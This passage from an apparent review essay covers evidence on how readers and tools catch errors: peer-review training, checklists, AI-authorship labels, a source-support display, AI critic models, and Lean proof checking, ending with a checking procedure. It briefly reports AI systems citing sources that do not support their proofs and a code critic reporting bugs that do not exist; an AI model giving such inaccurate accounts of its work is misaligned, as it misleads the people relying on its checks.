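The *BMJ* experiment in which referees missed most of the planted errors also tested whether training helped. Schroter and colleagues randomly assigned reviewers to a workshop, a self-taught package or no training. *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?* (2023), a review of ten trials by Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, reports that trained reviewers found 3.25 of nine major errors on average, and untrained reviewers found 2.7. Trained reviewers therefore found about half an error more each, but still missed nearly two thirds of the errors. Cochrane rates the evidence for this small gain as low-certainty.

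According to *What works for peer review and decision-making in research funding*, the self-taught package worked better than the workshop. Reviewers who used it found more errors and also rejected more papers, but the improvement did not last. The trial included no sound papers, so it can't show whether these reviewers had become more perceptive or just harsher.

Checklists have had mixed results. Cochrane found that emails reminding reviewers to use a reporting checklist made almost no difference to how completely 421 manuscripts reported their methods and results. But *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers* found that trained junior researchers with an online checklist tool were more accurate than journals' usual process at detecting inadequate reporting in accounts of randomised trials. Unlike a reminder, the tool takes the reviewer through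 specific items. However, the comparison changed the reviewers and their training as well as the tool, so the tool may not account for all of the improvement.

Because fluency may make readers careless, researchers also tested whether print that is hard to read makes them more careful. In 2007 Alter and colleagues gave 40 Princeton students three short problems with tempting wrong answers. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, so the ball costs five cents, not ten. Students who saw the problems in a hard-to-read font got more of them right. The finding became famous, but in *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems* (2015), Meyer and colleagues pooled the original data with 16 attempts to repeat the experiment and found no effect on the share of problems solved. Difficult fonts did slow people down slightly. This result is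 also a reason for caution about Song and Schwarz's finding that people fall for the Moses question less often when it is harder to process.

### Labels

Labels saying that a machine wrote a text are easy to add, and laws in several places now require them. They are meant to make readers check more carefully. If this works, the labels should lower belief in false text without changing belief in true text.

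By contrast, *Visible sources and invisible risks* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) found that an AI label made readers worse at telling true posts from false ones. Its 433 participants in China saw eight short posts about food and health, four accurate and four false, all written by GPT-4 in the style of the social network Weibo. Each post appeared either with or without a red notice saying that it "was detected as being generated by AI". On a five-point scale, the notice lowered the credibility of accurate posts by about 0.2 points and raised that of false posts, by about 0.7 points if the paper's coefficients mean what they seem to.

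Lin and Zhang suggest that Chinese readers tend to see AI as objective, which helps false claims that sound factual, and as cold, which hurts good explanations. A simpler possible explanation is that the notice only made people less sure of their own judgment. The researchers had chosen accurate posts that a test group rated above 3.5 and false ones that it rated between 1.5 and 2.5, so less confident readers would have moved their ratings towards the middle of the scale, down for accurate posts and up for false ones. The study also used only eight posts, so it would be good to see the result repeated before anyone relies on it.

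Telling readers that an AI had written an argument didn't make them more suspicious of it in an American experiment by Gallegos and colleagues, according to *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing* (Hedrih, 2026). The 1,601 participants read a model's argument about a policy, such as paying college athletes. The label named an expert AI or a human expert as the writer, and some participants saw no label. The arguments moved support by 9.74 percentage points on average, and the label affected neither this shift nor ratings of accuracy, although 92% of participants said they believed the label. The researchers had corrected errors in the arguments beforehand, so the experiment doesn't show whether a label would help readers notice a mistake.

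*Equally Credible?* (Ptaszek and Metzger, 2026) may help explain why labels have so little effect. Participants found items labelled as AI-written and human-written about equally credible, except for a slight preference for social media posts labelled as human-written. They judged both using a similar number of cues, and mostly the same ones, which suggests that the labels didn't change how they read.

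Altay and Gilardi had earlier found that a label lowered belief in headlines even when they were true. So in different experiments, labels have produced general suspicion, no effect, and a loss of sensitivity. Perhaps this is because a label identifies who wrote the text but doesn't show whether its claims have support, which is what readers need to know.

### A display of the evidence

Zhang and colleagues tried to give readers that information. Their display, "provenance density", is a panel beside the text that shows how many of the text's claims have supporting sources (five of five, for example) and can name some of the sources. Each of 81 people read three short texts and rated them from 0 (completely fabricated) to 10 (completely factual). The fabrications included an invented Chinese dynasty and an invented molecule in tea.

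| What readers saw | Average rating of false texts | Average rating of true texts |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 6.28 (silk, matcha) | 5.78 (quantum computing) |
| "Made with AI" banner | 5.04 (quantum computing) | 6.70 (silk, matcha) |
| Evidence display | 3.93 (matcha) | 8.08 (silk, quantum computing) |

As the topics in brackets show, all the true texts without a label were about quantum computing and none of the false ones were, while with the banner all the false texts were about quantum computing and none of the true ones were. If readers found texts on quantum computing about 1.1 points harder to believe than texts on the other topics, this alone would explain why the banner seemed to help. It might also explain why readers who saw no label rated the false texts slightly above the true ones, which the paper presents as evidence that fluency misled them.

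The gap of more than four points with the evidence display is too large for the topic to explain. But the display was always right, because the researchers set it by hand to show full support for true texts and none for false ones. The trial therefore shows that people follow a reliable signal, though they would probably follow a wrong one too. It doesn't show that they became better at finding flaws themselves.

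A real display would often be wrong. Zhang and colleagues also built a working version, which splits a text into claims, searches the web for each one, and gives more weight to reputable sources that share the claim's key words. It then lowers the score if a model contradicts itself when asked the same question five times. On 200 answers, 41 of them false, a randomly chosen true answer outscored a randomly chosen false one 53.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The web search alone did no better than guessing (47%), partly because some web pages support popular misconceptions. The check for contradictions did better (60%).

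Even a perfect version would miss some hidden flaws, because it counts the support for claims on the page and so can't detect a missing premise. For example, the argument that mentors reduce departures could score full marks for its figures even though it leaves out a premise.

### AI critics

A reader can also ask a model to look for errors. In 2022 William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to criticise summaries, and people who saw these critiques found about 50% more flaws. In 2024 Nat McAleese and colleagues, also at OpenAI, trained a critic for computer code. It caught more bugs than paid human reviewers, but it also reported bugs that weren't there. People working with the critic caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer false ones.

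These models are now far out of date, and the need for checking has grown. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, had groups of AI agents work on optimisation and physical science for a few weeks, and estimate that reviewing the output would take them months. They found no major scientific error in the part they had checked. They also cite a survey of 637 scientists in which 46% of those who save time with AI spend more than a quarter of the time saved checking its output.

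Current models can find errors that experts miss, but their success depends heavily on how they search. Liu describes a number theory paper that two Claude models and OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-6 Astra, reviewed for 12 rounds without finding an error. OSVerify, a checker running the older GPT-5.6 Sol, then found one. In OSVerify, one agent proposes errors and another tries to confirm them, much as people working with the 2024 critic could reject its false bug reports. Liu's cases show that 12 rounds of review can miss an error, but we can't use them to estimate how often OSVerify misses errors or raises false alarms, because Liu helped build it and chose which cases to report.

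Models do much worse when they have to judge whether an idea is any good. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two proposals for AI safety research was better, and compared their answers with those of experienced researchers. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers and 50% for guessing. With so few pairs, the uncertainty is about ten percentage points either way, so even the best model may have been little better than chance. There was some evidence that the models gave too much weight to whether a proposal answered the question and too little to its merits. An AI critic is therefore more useful for checking whether a step is valid than for judging whether an idea is worth pursuing.

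The same study suggests that discussion may help human readers. The researchers first judged the proposals alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues compared each person's preferences with those of two researchers from a different discussion, so partners who had merely persuaded each other would not count as agreeing. Agreement was 53% before the discussions, and 68% afterwards among judgments that people felt strongly about. Some of the gain must come from leaving out the doubtful judgments, and people can agree and be wrong. But some disagreements arose because somebody had misread the proposal, and discussion is a good way to catch such mistakes.

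### What a proof checker checks

Mathematics allows a much stricter check. In Lean, the language used for several recent machine-written proofs, the author writes the definitions, the theorem and every step in a form that a computer can check. A small program called the kernel, the only part that users have to trust, then checks each step, and the result doesn't depend on how well the proof reads or who wrote it.

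The rule for cancelling a common factor shows how this works:

if x × c = y × c and c ≠ 0, then x = y

In Lean, using this rule means supplying a proof of each condition. In the proof that 2 = 1, x is a + b, y is b and c is a − b. The author can supply the equation, but also needs a proof that a − b is not zero, and the first line of the argument says that a = b. There is no such proof, so Lean would reject the step. (Lean's standard library does allow division by zero, and by convention gives the answer 0. An author could therefore divide both sides by a − b, but would get only 0 = 0 and still couldn't cancel.)

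By the measures used for human readers, Lean has a near-perfect detection rate for invalid steps and a very high false alarm rate for ordinary written proofs. It would reject the sound proof about multiples of three, as well as the bad ones, until somebody filled in all the steps that mathematicians leave out. Once Lean accepts a proof, the theorem as written in Lean is almost certainly true.

However, the theorem Lean checks may not be the one the author meant. Suppose someone responds to the error message for the false proof by adding a − b ≠ 0 to the theorem's assumptions. Lean would then accept every line, having checked that if a = b and a − b ≠ 0, then 2 = 1. That theorem is valid only because no numbers satisfy both assumptions, so we learn nothing from it. Lean would also accept the student argument that assumed n was a multiple of 3 if someone had entered the converse as the theorem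 to be proved.

A reader of a checked proof therefore has to compare the formal statement, and the definitions it uses, with the claim in words, which is usually far less work than reading the proof. Liu reports that the Lean version of OpenAI's September proof about fluid flow has about 230,000 lines, and that mathematicians dispute whether its formal statement captures the informal one. Gusev and Bernal Neira describe checking this match as part of the independent review.

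Lean would be less help with the argument about mentors. To formalise it, the author would have to write down the missing premise, that staff who asked for a mentor would have left as often as everyone else without one. This would help the manager, who could then see the premise. But Lean could only confirm that the conclusion follows from the premise, not that the premise is true.

### A procedure for readers

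Nobody has tested the following procedure as a whole, but some evidence supports each step. It takes too long to use on every report. The argument about mentors serves as the example.

1. Restate the claim, and check that the argument is about that claim. One of Weber's mathematicians rejected a proof at its second line because it assumed what it should have proved, while most students checked the algebra and never noticed. The manager's claim is that giving everyone a mentor will reduce departures, but the evidence is about people who asked for one.

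2. Find the hardest step and read it first. That is where the AI systems in the First Proof project tended to hurry. Here the hard step is the word "so", which takes the reader from what happened to some staff to what would happen to all of them.

3. Name the warrant for that step, with its conditions. This is what the self-explanation training teaches, though only its effect on comprehension is known. If the warrant is a citation, look it up, since some of the rejected First Proof solutions cited sources that did not support them. In the mentor argument, the warrant is that having a mentor caused people to stay.

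4. Test a special case, preferably one that might break the argument. The number 9 refutes the false line in Weber's proof about primes, but 13 fits it, so a case that works proves little. The manager could imagine a company where mentors are useless and only people who plan to stay ask for one. Its records would look just like hers.

5. Look for what is missing, using specific questions. Omissions were the hardest errors for Park and colleagues' readers to notice, and when the researchers tested a model, definitions of the errors helped it more than a general reminder to check for missing premises. For a claim about causes, a good question is how people came to be in each group, which is close to the one that the *BMJ*'s referees handled best. In the advice about mentors, the only clue is the word "asked".
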